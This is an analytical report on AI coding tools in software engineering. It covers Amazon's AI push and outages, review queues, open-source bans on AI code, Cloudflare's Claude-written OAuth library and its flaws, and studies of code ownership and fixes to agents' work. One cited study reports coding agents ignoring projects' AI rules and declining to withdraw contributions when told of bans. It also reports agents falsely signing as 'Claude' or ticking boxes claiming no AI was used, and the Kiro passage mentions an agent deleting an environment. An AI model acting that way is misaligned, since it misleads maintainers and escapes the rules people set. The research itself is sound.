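Amazon set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI each week. Early in 2026, according to The Decoder, it also began using internal leaderboards to track how many tokens (the small pieces of text that AI models process) each employee used. Officially, these numbers didn't count in performance reviews. Employees told the Financial Times that managers looked at them anyway, and one described "so much pressure" to use the tools (Fortune, 2026). Asia Business Daily's *Amazon Encourages Use of In-house AI Tool 'Kiro'* cites a February report that use of the tools does count in evaluations.

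Amazon later removed the leaderboard, and Treadwell told staff "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI", according to HR Brew. Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* that by November 2026 the company had revised its software engineering guidelines to put results for customers ahead of how much AI engineers use.

Amazon cut roughly 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and 16,000 more in January. Several engineers told the Financial Times that the cuts had increased the number of urgent incidents they dealt with each day. Amazon disputes that the cuts caused more disruptions.

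There is less evidence about deadlines. eWeek's *Amazon Workers Warn Rapid AI Push Risks Jobs, Climate, and Democratic Norms* reports that one engineer told the Guardian her managers expected her team "to do twice as much work because of AI tools". Gizmodo's *Amazon Employees Say AI Is Just Increasing Workload* quotes another, who said management presented speed as "the number one priority". Amazon replied that the Guardian had drawn broad conclusions from a few interviews. That is a fair point about a company of Amazon's size, but the two engineers could still be right about their own teams.

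Quinn lists the job cuts, the push for AI and the incidents as a chain of events, which comes close to saying that Amazon caused the outages by dismissing reviewers and demanding more code. He may be right, but the links are inference. According to Roytburg, most of the people who lost their jobs in October were middle managers, so it isn't clear how many reviewers Amazon lost. The reported documents show that the change on 5 March skipped the approval process, but not why. The engineer may have had a deadline, or her team may have skipped the process for years without trouble.

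### Evidence about hurried review

Evidence from other companies makes the story more plausible without proving it. ActivTrak, which sells software that monitors office work, analysed the activity of about 164,000 workers. Roytburg reports that after these workers adopted AI tools, their time on email and chat more than doubled, and their time on focused, uninterrupted work fell by 9%. Careful review needs uninterrupted time, but the analysis covers office work in general, and people who took up AI may have been getting busier anyway.

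Hembree (2026), in *Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Fails*, reports that Amazon's top security engineer has argued that human approval breaks down under repetition because "humans are not terribly consistent". Claude Code and Codex try to reduce this approval fatigue by asking for approval less often. The engineer's claim is one expert's opinion, reported second-hand, and not a measurement.

In a 2026 New Relic survey, most teams said they often ship AI-generated code without checking it line by line, according to Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code*. Leaders rated AI code above code written by their own staff, yet a large majority of organisations had at least one production failure tied to AI code within six months. Some engineers reported spending up to a third of their week sorting out and reworking such code.

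The survey comes from New Relic, which sells software for monitoring live systems, and the leaders it surveyed agreed almost unanimously that such monitoring is essential. The article gives no sample size. It claims that AI-generated code introduces nearly twice as many critical problems as "peer-reviewed human-authored code". Colleagues had reviewed the human code, while much of the AI code had no close review, so the gap could come from who wrote the code, who checked it, or both.

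### A queue in front of one owner

Reviewers can come under pressure even when nobody sets an unreasonable deadline. The following example uses invented numbers and does not describe Amazon.

Suppose one person owns the payment company's login code and can review 10 changes a day. In the simplest model of a queue, changes arrive at random around a steady average, some reviews take longer than others, and she reviews changes in the order they arrive. If she can review *c* changes a day and an average of *a* changes arrive each day, the average time from a change's arrival to the end of its review is 1/(*c* − *a*) days.

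| Changes arriving per day | Share of her time spent reviewing | Average time per change | Average number of changes waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 days | 99 |

Going from 9 changes a day to 9.9 adds 10% to her work but makes the average change take ten times as long, because she can't use idle time from a quiet morning on changes that arrive in the afternoon. When she has plenty of spare time, she soon clears the backlog from a busy day. With only 1% of her time to spare, the backlog lasts for weeks, and the next busy day adds to it. If 10 or more changes arrive each day, the queue grows without limit.

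These are long-run averages, and a queue that started empty would take years to settle at 10 days. Real arrivals are less regular than the model assumes, especially when an agent opens thirty pull requests in an afternoon. The exact figures therefore matter less than how sharply delay rises as an owner runs out of spare time.

Long before the average reached 10 days, somebody would complain, and there are several easy ways to give in:

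- She could hurry. In an eight-hour day, 10 reviews take 48 minutes each. If she cuts that to 40 minutes, she can review 12, and the average time per change falls from 10 days to about half a day.
- Her manager could allow exceptions. If one change in eleven skips her review because it looks trivial or urgent, arrivals fall from 9.9 a day to 9, and the average falls to one day.
- The team could shrink the reserved area. Removing a directory that produces 0.9 changes a day has the same effect as the exceptions, but it is harder to undo because nobody has to ask for it again.

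Each of these looks like a small concession with a very large reward, so a reservation can weaken without anyone deciding to abandon it. But she might have spent the eight minutes checking whether the lockout counts seconds or milliseconds.

Hiring a second owner who works just as fast cuts the average time per change to about 0.13 days at 9.9 changes a day, if each change needs only one owner's approval. If both must approve every change, each must again read all 9.9, and the average returns to at least 10 days. Amazon's reset reportedly required two reviewers, so it could have created queues long enough that people would be tempted to skip the process, unless its teams had time to spare or made fewer changes. The reported rule on senior approval would have had a similar problem, because urging everyone to use AI also increases the number of changes senior engineers must approve.

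### Would automatic safeguards protect better than approval?

Another response to the outages is to focus less on who approves a change and more on limiting the damage a bad one can do. Automatic tests run before release, and their accuracy doesn't drop with fatigue as a reviewer's can. In a staged release, the company then installs the new version for perhaps 1% of customers, compares their error rate with everyone else's, and continues only if nothing looks wrong. If something does, an automatic rollback restores the old version.

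Amazon's own explanation, that its systems let one team's error spread too far, supports this approach. As a rough illustration, if the change of 5 March had reached only 1% of shoppers, and the losses had shrunk in proportion, Amazon would have lost 63,000 orders instead of 6.3 million. Real failures are often harder to contain, because a change that damages a shared database can affect everyone at once. Still, a second signature seems unlikely to prevent as much loss reliably. Help Net Security notes that AI-written code tends to fail in unusual cases or when several processes run at once, and that a reviewer who scans a pull request has little chance of spotting such faults.

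These safeguards work best when a failure is obvious and the company can reverse it. Wrong delivery times at checkout probably meet both conditions. A lockout that lasts four seconds instead of an hour isn't obvious, because it produces no errors and customers may even complain less. Rolling back code can't retrieve card numbers that a thief already has, or restore an environment that an agent has deleted, as in the Kiro outage. A firm limit on the agent's permissions would have helped more in that case.

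Automation can also cause outages. A much larger AWS disruption in October 2025 began in the automatic management of DNS, the system that turns names into network addresses. Hall (2026) explains in *AI code quality* that a race condition, a fault that depends on the order in which two processes finish, erased the address of a database service. He stresses that the published cause was a defect in automation, not AI-written code.

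On 5 March, the deployment software could have enforced approval by refusing any change without a record of it. The engineer then couldn't have skipped the process by accident or in a hurry. Treadwell promised longer-term safeguards, both "deterministic" ones that follow fixed rules and "agentic" ones that use AI. A check for a missing approval should be deterministic, since it needs no judgement.

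Someone has to look after these safeguards too. An agent that can raise the error threshold for stopping a release can let a bad version reach everyone, so the release stages and rollback scripts belong on the list of critical components along with the tests. For most of a shopping site, staged release is probably worth more than a second approval. Code that can fail silently or permanently still needs an owner who reads each change, and the team should keep the reserved area small enough that the owner has time to spare in an ordinary week.

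## Must people write the code? Open-source bans and Cloudflare's login library

Amazon's reported reset and Anthropic's strict tiers both require people to approve important code, but either people or AI can write it. Some open-source projects go further and refuse AI-written code, even if someone has checked it carefully. Cloudflare took the opposite view in 2025, when it published a login library that Claude had largely written and its engineers had reviewed.

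### What the projects forbid

NetBSD, an operating system, has restricted AI-written code since May 2024, when a developer announced the rule in *Adds the current policy on LLM generated code to the website* (2024). Under NetBSD's *Commit Guidelines*, code from a large language model is "presumed to be tainted code", meaning the project may have no right to distribute it. Developers can't commit such code without prior written approval from core, the team that runs the project. The guidelines call for more approval for more intrusive changes, from none for an obvious fix to core's consent for a whole new package, but the rule on AI-written code is the same for every change.

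The council of Gentoo, a version of Linux, voted unanimously in April 2024 to ban AI-assisted contributions (Górny, 2024). Gentoo's *AI policy* (2024) forbids any content created "with the assistance of" language tools, so it covers documentation as well as code. The council can revisit the ban if somebody makes the case for a tool that raises no copyright, ethical or quality concerns. The ban applies only to Gentoo's own work, including the build instructions used to install software. Gentoo still packages software that other projects develop with AI, so its users can run a kernel that contains AI-written code.

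The Zig programming language has a broader ban. Its code of conduct bars AI-written patches, bug reports and comments, and contributors can't use a language model even to translate a comment into English.

The Linux kernel accepts AI-written code if a person takes responsibility for it. That person has to review the code, check that its licence is compatible, and sign for it. An agent isn't allowed to sign. The kernel also asks contributors to name the tool in a tag. In *code-provenance*, Tsirkin (2026) proposed that QEMU copy the kernel's tags, and gave an example that identifies both the agent and the model.

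The compiler project LLVM has a similar policy, according to Phoronix's *LLVM Adopts "Human In The Loop" Policy For AI/Tool-Assisted Contributions*. Contributors can use any tool, but they must read everything it produces before asking anyone else to read it, and they must be able to answer questions about it.

QEMU is a program that imitates a whole computer so that one machine can run software made for another. Its developers banned AI-generated contributions in 2025, but by May 2026 they were debating whether to partly relax the ban.

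| Project | AI-written code | Main reasons | Exceptions | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NetBSD | Barred by default | Licensing | Core's written approval | Developers apply the rule to their own commits |
| Gentoo | Barred | Copyright, quality, ethics | None, but the council can revisit the ban | The policy names no check |
| Zig | Barred, as are AI-written reports and comments | Training contributors, review burden | None | Maintainers reject what they recognise |
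| QEMU, 2025 ban | Barred | Copyright | By agreement with the project | Maintainers decline known or suspected AI work |
| Linux kernel | Allowed | A person can answer for it | Not needed | A person signs, and names the tool |

### Why it matters who wrote the code

Copyright is the clearest reason to require human authorship. QEMU's contributors add a line to each patch to certify, under the Developer's Certificate of Origin, that they have the right to submit it. But a model may have reproduced part of a program whose licence forbids this use, and a reviewer can read every line, find no faults, and still not know where the code came from. According to Borisov, in *GCC Adopts Policy Rejecting Significant AI-Generated Code*, the compiler collection GCC won't accept a substantial AI-written patch even if a contributor rewrites it by hand, because the result still derives from the model's output.

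It is less clear how much anyone should worry about this. In *docs/devel*, the proposal to relax QEMU's ban, Bonzini (2026) observes that projects that accept AI-assisted code haven't run into serious legal trouble so far. Red Hat, a software company, has judged the risk acceptable. But QEMU's individual developers don't have a company's lawyers, and even an unfounded dispute would distract them for a long time. The payment company from the earlier sections could reasonably worry less. In any case, copyright doesn't help a team choose its critical components, because copied code is as unlawful on a help page as in the ledger.

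The burden on reviewers is a different kind of reason for a ban. Bonzini says that AI reduces the work of producing a patch but not the work of understanding it, and that reviewers can no longer assume the submitter thought about each line. QEMU has had the same trouble with bug reports. *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age* (Bennée, 2026) describes one account that filed 120 plausible reports within a few minutes. Another report is nearly 4,000 words long, and it takes a long read to find that it describes a program that stops when given corrupted data. Bennée can't tell whether that is serious and expects that a specialist will have to look.

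The burden on reviewers is a reason to limit how much AI-written code arrives, and perhaps to make contributors check it first, as LLVM does. It doesn't show that a person must type the code. The game engine Godot, which has too few volunteer reviewers, bans autonomous agents and substantial AI-generated code and requires a person to review and approve every pull request, according to Hackaday's *Godot’s New Contributing Policy Adds Barriers For AI Slop* (2026).

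Projects also review code to train people. A maintainer who spends an hour reviewing a newcomer's patch may gain nothing from the patch, but the newcomer could become a maintainer in three years. Loris Cro, who manages the Zig foundation's community work, defends the ban on these grounds. If the newcomer passes each comment to a model and pastes back the answer, the hour is wasted, even if the final patch is excellent. This seems a good reason for a project that depends on volunteers, and it could apply to a company that needs future owners for its login code. But it is a reason for people to write some code, perhaps the easier parts, and not necessarily the most dangerous parts.

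The argument that AI-generated code is poor has weakened more than the other arguments for a ban. Gentoo complained in 2024 that models produce plausible but meaningless content. Bonzini says a complete ban was easy to maintain when the models' output was rarely usable, but has become harder to justify as the tools have improved.

### QEMU's proposal to reserve part of its code

Of these projects, QEMU has come closest to reserving only its important parts for human authors. Under the 2025 ban, contributors could already ask for exceptions by explaining what they wanted to use AI for and why they could still certify the result. In *docs/code-provenance*, Bonzini admits that such exceptions don't "solve the AI copyright problem" and only record that the project finds an argument reasonable.

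The proposal of 29 May 2026 would let contributors use AI without asking for four kinds of work:

- mechanical changes, if no ordinary tool can make them reliably
- bug fixes of up to 20 lines, not counting tests
- documentation and comments
- tests, if the contributor confirms that each one fails without the code it is meant to check

Anything else would need a maintainer's agreement beforehand. The proposal particularly mentions core code that other parts depend on and that the project couldn't easily remove if a problem were found years later. Contributors would still sign for the whole patch and add a line to say whether they used AI for code, tests, documentation or research. This text was under discussion in May, so anyone planning a contribution should check QEMU's current policy page.

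The proposal reserves code that would be hard to remove, which only partly overlaps with critical code. Code for a large new device that nothing else uses might be easy to delete and still let an attacker out of the imitated computer. The 20-line allowance also applies everywhere, so an AI-written fix that changes one number in security code would qualify, even if it confused seconds with milliseconds in the login lockout. QEMU's proposal and GCC's policy both make allowances for AI-written tests because tests are separate from the main program. That is nearly the opposite of how tests would be treated if security were the aim, and the payment company reserves its login tests.

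Peter Maydell, another QEMU developer, objected to letting individual maintainers grant permission. He argued that maintainers could decide for themselves if the concern was their workload, but that the project should apply one rule to everyone if it wanted to limit the damage from copied code. Michael Tsirkin replied that a maintainer might recognise code so specific to QEMU that the chance of accidental copying is tiny. Both points seem right, and the disagreement comes from using one rule for two purposes. A payment company would have the same problem if its ledger team could waive a rule meant to protect the company's customers.

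Maydell was also unhappy about AI-written documentation, because only human readers check a manual, whereas code at least has to compile and pass tests. And a comment should record what the programmer intended, which a model can't recover by describing what the code does. If somebody had confused the units in the lockout code, an agent writing the comment above it might describe the mistaken 3.6-second lockout as if it were intended.

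Not every project is relaxing its rules. In September 2026, developers of the mapping program QGIS were discussing moving to a strict ban, which nyalldawson (2026) formally proposed in *Add QEP428*. GCC's policy makes exceptions for trivial changes and test cases. None of these projects requires human authorship only for the components whose failure would do the most harm.

### Do agents follow a ban?

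A project can usually enforce a ban only if contributors are honest. Daniel Berrangé, who proposed QEMU's original ban, wrote that reviewers ultimately have to trust what people tell them about a patch's origins. He saw the policy mainly as a way to shift legal responsibility to anyone who broke it. That is a sensible aim for a legal rule, but it doesn't prevent faulty code from getting into a login function.

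Honesty may also not be enough, because a contributor can hand a task to an agent without looking up the rules. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) cites estimates that put the adoption of coding agents on GitHub at close to 30% overall and 76% in new projects by early 2026. It would help if agents noticed when a project doesn't accept their work.

Coding agents almost never follow a repository's rules on AI, according to a registered study that Dhuri cites to support the claim that a rules file is only advice. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) took 106 real issues from 49 repositories with written rules on AI. The rules called for one of four actions: refusing to contribute, disclosing AI help, running certain checks, or handing a step over to a person. Each agent received an issue and a copy of the repository from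 before the fix, and had to produce commits and a pull request description. The researchers froze their prompts, scoring and analysis plan in advance.

Without a reminder, agents opened the relevant policy file in 12 of 347 runs, or 3.5%. That count excludes runs where an automatically loaded instruction file already contained the rule. Agents broke the rules in 248 of the runs without a reminder, and in 242 of those they hadn't opened the policy.

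The researchers then quoted the exact rule in an instruction file. In a separate condition, they let the agent finish, told it which rule it had broken, and asked it to put things right. The ranges below are for four agents:

| What the rule asks | Complied unaided | Complied when the file quoted the rule | Complied after one correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to contribute | 0% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
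| Disclose AI use | 17–40% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Run required checks | 4–92% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Hand a step to a person | 0% | No estimate | 0–33% |

Agents will usually add a missing step when someone points it out, but they rarely withdraw finished work. When the researchers told Codex with GPT-5.5 that the project banned AI code and asked it to withdraw its contribution, it kept the contribution in all 30 runs. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 withdrew in 7 of 30. The paper's abstract says that agents never refused under any condition, which overstates this result. The bottom row matters most for reserved code, because some of these rules required a person to write the fix. In 37 unprompted runs, no agent stopped to leave the protected step to a person.

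Some of the disclosures were also false. Agents running GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek signed pull requests as "Claude", and some ticked a box stating that nobody had used AI. A project that relies on these statements to find AI-written code would miss such cases. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent's software fill in the model's name, since it can identify which model is running.

The agents arguably did nothing wrong, since their user asked for a fix and nothing left the test environment. A person could still have read the policy and decided not to submit the patch. That matters less to a maintainer who receives the patch from someone who didn't read the policy either. The samples are also small. Zero refusals in 30 runs is consistent with a true refusal rate of up to 11.6%, and the numbers for handing over a step come from only nine or ten runs per agent. Newer models may also behave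 better.

A second benchmark, *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), suggests that finding the rules is the easier problem to fix. Unaided agents complied with policies on AI-assisted contributions only 15% of the time, often failing because they left out a required disclosure. In more than half of the attempts, agents retrieved no policy text, partly because their software cut off long output. When the researchers put all the policies in one local file, agents opened it in 91.6% of runs.

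Agents do seem able to stop when software refuses their requests. In Dhuri's experiment, they stopped and reported the problem in 44 of the 45 runs in which a service refused a request. The tasks and models differ too much for a strict comparison, but the result fits Yang and colleagues' advice that projects serious about a ban should enforce it outside the agent. They suggest an automatic check that blocks the merge, a required human review, or a bot that closes agents' pull requests.

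These measures are weaker for an open-source project than for a company. The payment company can install a deny rule for `login/` on every developer's machine, but NetBSD doesn't control outside contributors' machines. A bot that closes agents' pull requests also misses AI-written code submitted under a person's name.

### How Claude wrote Cloudflare's library

Cloudflare's workers-oauth-provider is a library that implements OAuth, a standard that lets a person give one program access to her account on another without sharing her password. Suppose she wants an AI assistant to read the notes she keeps with an online service. The assistant sends her browser to the service, where she approves the request, and the assistant gets a token, a long secret string that gives access to her notes. The library handles the service's side of this exchange. Because it controls access to data, it would be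 critical under NIST's definition, and a team that applied the trusted-computing-base test would reserve it too.

Kenton Varda, the Cloudflare engineer behind the library, says in its README that he started the project as a sceptic, expecting to laugh at Claude's code. He found it surprisingly good, though not perfect. When something was wrong, he mostly told Claude to fix it and reviewed the result. Cloudflare left many of his prompts in the commit history, so outsiders can compare what he asked for with what Claude produced.

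Varda later estimated that the library took a few days and would have taken weeks or perhaps months to write by hand. He added that the job suited AI unusually well because it involved implementing a well-known standard on a well-known platform.

According to Cloudflare's README, security experts who already knew the relevant standards thoroughly checked every line against them. Claude wrote most of the code, people approved it, and Varda answered for it in public. If expert approval can replace human authorship for critical code, it should work in a project like this.

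Neil Madden, a security specialist who wrote a book on protecting the interfaces between programs, examined the library in June 2025 and was less satisfied. He found too few tests for such a critical component, and settings that let pages on any website call parts of it. He also found that the function that generates random strings slightly favoured some characters, which he considered a minor fault. He thought the library was a decent start but wouldn't yet recommend it.

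### The missing check

By then Cloudflare had already disclosed a more serious mistake, which the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists as CVE-2025-4143. It concerns the address to which the service sends its reply after a login. A normal login works like this:

1. The assistant registers with the notes service and lists the web addresses at which it can receive replies.
2. When the user wants to connect the two, the assistant sends her browser to the service with its own name and one of those addresses.
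3. The service checks that the address is on the assistant's list.
4. The user approves, and the service sends her browser to that address with a one-time code.
5. The assistant exchanges the code for a token.

The library left out step 3. It checked the address only during the exchange in step 5.

An attacker could therefore make a link that named the real assistant but gave the attacker's address for the reply. If the user clicked it, the service could send the code to the attacker, who might then exchange it for a token and read her notes. The later check could not prevent this, because the attacker already had the code and could name a permitted address when exchanging it.

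The attack also required that the user had approved the assistant before and that the service was set up to approve returning programs without asking again. The library left that choice to the developers who used it, and many services do approve automatically because people dislike answering the same question twice.

According to the vulnerability notice, the check is a basic and well-known requirement. Varda had thought about it a lot while designing the library, the notice says, but somehow forgot to make sure it was in the code.

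A second flaw, CVE-2025-4144, let an attacker skip PKCE, a different protection that ties the one-time code to the program that started the login. Cloudflare fixed both flaws in the spring of 2025. The company kept developing the library and recommended it in its documentation to developers who connect AI assistants to online services.

### Would a person have remembered it?

The case is good evidence against the claim that expert review makes authorship irrelevant because experts will catch the well-known mistakes. The experts here were looking for departures from the standards, and they missed one that the standards discuss at length. The mistake was hard to catch partly because it was an omission, which a reviewer has to notice without a wrong line to react to.

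Writing the function by hand might have helped with that. Someone who types it has to decide what to do with the reply address, and may remember the check then. The reader of a model's finished code doesn't have to make that decision and, because the code looks complete, may assume it includes a check she remembers discussing.

But people have left out this check for as long as they have written OAuth services by hand, which is largely why the standard warns about it so insistently. Varda might also have forgotten it in code he wrote himself, and the same colleagues would have reviewed that code. To find out, Cloudflare would have needed at least a second version, written by people from the same design and reviewed with equal care. It had none, and even one pair of libraries would prove little, because either team could have been lucky. The library was also famous for being AI-written, so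 it probably got more scrutiny than most new login code. Nobody knows how many flaws the same scrutiny would turn up in comparable libraries written by people.

The case doesn't settle whether human authorship makes critical code safer. If Varda's estimate is right, requiring people to write the library would have added weeks of work for only a chance that someone would remember the check. A test that sends a login request with an unlisted address and confirms that the library refuses it takes a few minutes to write. Madden's complaint about the tests is therefore probably more useful than any complaint about the author.

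Someone still has to think of that test, and an agent that omits the check may also omit the test. Before any agent starts work, the payment company could have a person list what the login code must refuse, much as a team that relies on proofs needs a person to choose the rules. A second person would then match each item to a test that fails when the check is missing. This wouldn't be enough for NetBSD, because no test can show where the code came from. But for a company mainly worried about strangers getting into its customers' accounts, preparing the list and matching the tests is probably a better use of an expert's week than writing the library by hand.

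## What ownership did for Windows, and who repairs agents' code

Cloudflare's library is only one case. Researchers have broader evidence on the related question of whether a component fails less often when one person makes most of the changes to it. *Don't Touch My Code!* (Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, 2011) studied this in Windows Vista and Windows 7, which date from long before coding agents.

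### How the Windows study measured ownership

The study treated each Windows binary (a program file or shared library) as a component. For each binary, the researchers counted the changes each developer had made. Their two main measures were the top contributor's share of the changes and the number of minor contributors, meaning developers who had each made less than 5% of the changes.

Suppose the payment company's login and ledger code each received 100 changes last year:

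| Component | Changes by each developer | Top contributor's share | Minor contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login | 70, 16, 4, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1 | 70% | 6 |
| Ledger | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 25% | 0 |

The login code has a clear main contributor, but six other people change it occasionally. The ledger has no main contributor, but everyone who changes it does so often. The two measures can therefore differ on which component has stronger ownership. Neither measure depends on whom the company has named as the owner, so a security team listed in CODEOWNERS that only reviewed the login code would have a share of zero.

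Bird and colleagues found that binaries with more minor contributors had more faults discovered before release and more failures afterwards, while binaries with a stronger main contributor had fewer of both. An earlier report by the same researchers, *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (Gall, Devanbu and colleagues, 2010), found the same relationships in Vista, the Firefox browser and the programming tool Eclipse.

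Large, complicated binaries that change a lot would be expected to have more bugs and more contributors anyway. The researchers therefore used regression to estimate how failures vary with ownership among binaries that are alike on the other measured factors. Including ownership still improved the estimates. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) reports that the number of minor contributors was more closely associated with failures than size, complexity or churn (the amount of code changed).

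### Would assigning an owner have prevented the failures?

The obvious explanation is that minor contributors know less about the code and so make more mistakes. If that's right, a company could reduce failures by keeping minor contributors out or having a main contributor review their work.

But regression can only adjust for factors that were measured. A binary that many other parts of Windows rely on may attract changes from many teams and also be unusually hard to change safely. A late project may borrow developers from elsewhere and skip some testing. In both cases, having more minor contributors would be correlated with more failures even if those contributors' changes were fine, and naming an owner wouldn't remove the underlying problem.

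The researchers did not experiment by assigning owners to some binaries and not to others. The closest they came was removing the minor contributors' changes from their data, which made their predictions of which binaries had defects much worse. This shows that those changes help predict where the defects are. Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka (2015), in *Code Ownership and Software Quality*, later described the result as showing that removing such contributions can improve the software, which is a stronger claim than the result supports.

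Cause and effect could also run the other way, because a component that keeps breaking brings in people to fix it. Greiler and colleagues left bug fixes out of the ownership counts in their own study because they considered fixes of limited value for measuring it. They still found a relationship between ownership and bugs, so people arriving to fix bugs probably don't explain all of it, at least for the products they studied.

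### Later studies at Microsoft and in open source

Greiler and colleagues repeated the work on Office, Office 365, Exchange and Windows, using files and directories instead of whole binaries. A team can give a directory an owner much more easily than it can reorganise a binary. The researchers raised the threshold for a major contributor to 50% of the changes, since most files have only one or two contributors in a release.

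The relationship held in all four products. A statistical model using only ownership measures identified directories that had needed at least one bug fix. Typically, about 76% of the directories it flagged had needed a fix, and it found about 60% of all the directories that had. A model using only the number of edits did far worse, but its reported precision is exactly 0.19 for every product at both levels. That is odd, so the comparison warrants some caution.

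Files without a strong main contributor had six times as many bugs on average. That figure probably exaggerates the effect of ownership, because a file has to change several times before several people can have contributed to it, and each change can add a bug.

The interviews are more useful for deciding what to reserve. The Office team deliberately discouraged strong ownership. Its engineers worked across many files, and an expert in the area approved each change. The engineers worried about files that, to their surprise, several groups were changing at once, but not about files they had chosen to share. Greiler and colleagues advise teams not to enforce strong ownership without understanding its effects, partly because it stops knowledge from spreading. They do recommend an owner for code with unclear accountability, but the owner can follow the changes through review and need not be the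 only person allowed to make them.

The evidence from open source is weaker. Foucault, Teyton and colleagues (2015), in *On the Usefulness of Ownership Metrics in Open-Source Software Projects*, studied seven projects, including Rails, Jenkins and jQuery. They counted bug fixes after a release by reading commits by hand, because automatic methods miss many bugs and mislabel others. In most of the projects, as in Windows, modules had fewer fixes when the main contributor did a larger share of the work, and more fixes when there was a larger number of minor contributors.

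But the number of minor contributors was strongly correlated with the number of developers, at between 0.90 and 1.00 in every project, because most contributors to open-source projects make only a few changes. A team that already counts how many people have edited a module would therefore learn almost nothing from counting the minor contributors separately. The top contributor's share also added little to predictions based on lines of code, number of changes, churn and number of developers, and what it added was negligible in five of the seven projects.

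Foucault and colleagues also cite Rahman and Devanbu's study of individual lines, which found that buggy code was strongly associated with a single developer's work. One possible reason for the different result is that a lone author has nobody to notice her mistakes. A payment company can reasonably treat many occasional contributors to its ledger as a warning, but these studies don't show that giving the ledger a single owner would make it safer.

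### Who fixes agents' mistakes

If ownership means returning to repair one's own work, an agent might count as an owner. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues tested this by comparing 6,774 merged agent pull requests from 891 popular repositories with 5,044 merged pull requests by people. The agent pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025 and came from Codex, Devin, Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code.

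For each merged pull request, they looked for a later one in the same repository that merged within 30 days, was labeled as a fix and changed at least one of the same files. They ignored overlaps in files that change all the time, such as dependency lists. They found a possible fix for 22.9% of the agent pull requests that they could follow for the full 30 days.

Two people editing the same file may be working on unrelated problems, so the researchers also checked whether each later change repaired the earlier one. Two researchers labelled 50 pairs of changes and agreed on 45. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the remaining pairs, roughly 4,700. A researcher checked 60 of the pairs that the model had called direct fixes and found 54 correct. Only 4.5% of the agent pull requests had a confirmed fix, about a fifth of the share that had a possible fix.

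Agents' work needed repair more often than people's, with confirmed fixes within 30 days for 3.7% of agent merges and 2.3% of human merges. Within the same repositories, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The difference is probably real, but its size is quite uncertain, and the agents are from early 2025. The 30-day limit also misses problems found later, so a missing security check that nobody noticed for six months would count as code that needed no repair.

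Of the 263 confirmed fixes to agents' work, the same agent opened 69.6%, people opened 27.4%, and other agents opened the rest. People opened 89.1% of the fixes to human work. For the agents whose commits the researchers could identify, 76.4% of the fixing pull requests contained only commits by agents.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues conclude that agents "largely finish their own job", which gives the agents too much credit if it means that they took responsibility for the code. The study would count Copilot as fixing its own work even if a developer noticed that the login lockout lasted under four seconds, asked Copilot to correct it, and approved the result. "The same agent" also means only the same product, so the fix may come from a different session or even a different model. The researchers limit their claim to who wrote the fix and accept that people can also own code by reviewing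 it.

Among agent merges in the same repository that changed a similar number of files, a pull request with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix. An agent change to the ledger that took twenty commits therefore deserves a slower reading than one that took two, even if all the tests now pass.

### People made most commits to 508 agent-written files

A different study appears to contradict this. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite it as tracking 508 agent-generated files and finding that people made 83.2% of the commits. Readers could easily take that to mean that people spend much of their time repairing agents' code.

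*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) counted all kinds of maintenance, including new features, reorganised code and bug fixes. Most changes to agent-written files extended a feature. Files written by people had more bug fixes and more maintenance overall.

Both results can be true of the same code. Suppose Copilot creates a file for refunds that later receives six commits. People make five of them to add currencies, and Copilot makes the sixth to correct a rounding error in its original version. People have then done 83% of the maintenance, but Copilot has done all of the repairs.

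Most changes to agents' code may not be extensions. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also cite Rahman and Shihab, who agree that agents' code changes less often than human code but found that its changes were more often corrections. The two studies may have sorted commits differently or sampled different projects. Agents' code may change less often because it needs less attention, or because nobody feels able to change it. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) finds that agents' code can affect later maintenance, and calls for evaluations that measure more than whether an agent completed its task.

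### Who answers for the code under the providers' terms

Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, compared 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools as they stood in February 2026. The tools' providers generally let users keep and use the generated code, and make them responsible for whether it is correct and legal.

OpenAI's terms give users ownership of the output and require them to evaluate it, with human review "as appropriate". Anthropic's consumer terms put use of the service "solely at your own risk" and cap the company's total liability at the greater of $100 and the amount the customer paid. Cursor and Replit require users to cover certain losses or legal claims that arise from their use. OpenAI gives some business customers more protection by covering them against some claims about its output, unless they turned off or ignored the relevant safety features.

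Treude argues that these contracts treat delegating work to an agent as ordinary tool use. Under them, the user has the same responsibility whether she accepted one suggested line or left an agent to change forty files overnight. He considers this reasonable when the user supervises closely, but increasingly hard to justify when she doesn't.

Cursor goes further and sells a product that can approve pull requests. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) compares the product with Cursor's terms of August 2026, which make the user responsible for evaluating suggestions. The user sets the criteria once, and Cursor's software then evaluates each change and records an approval. On an ordinary reading of the contract, the two are consistent, because the user can delegate the evaluation and remain responsible for it. The payment company would still be responsible for a bad approval by Cursor's own software.

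These terms divide responsibility between the provider and its customer, but the payment company has to decide for itself which employee is responsible for understanding the login code. Otherwise, if an agent's change lets strangers into customers' accounts, the company may have no employee whose job was to understand that code, and it can't expect much help from the provider.

### When the named author didn't write the code

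In the Windows study, a developer's share of the changes to a component was a rough guide to how well she knew the code and how responsible she was for it. This was plausible because she had to understand the component at least partly to change it. Using an agent weakens that connection between changing code and understanding it.

Suppose the developer who made 70 of last year's 100 changes to the login code had an agent write 60 of them. If the commits carry her name, her share is still 70%. Codex's commits do appear under the developer's own account, and fewer than 2% carry any sign of the agent, so Takerngsaksiri and colleagues had to leave Codex out of their count of commits. Treude notes that OpenAI's terms forbid users to present its output as human-generated, but it isn't clear that a name in a commit's author field does that.

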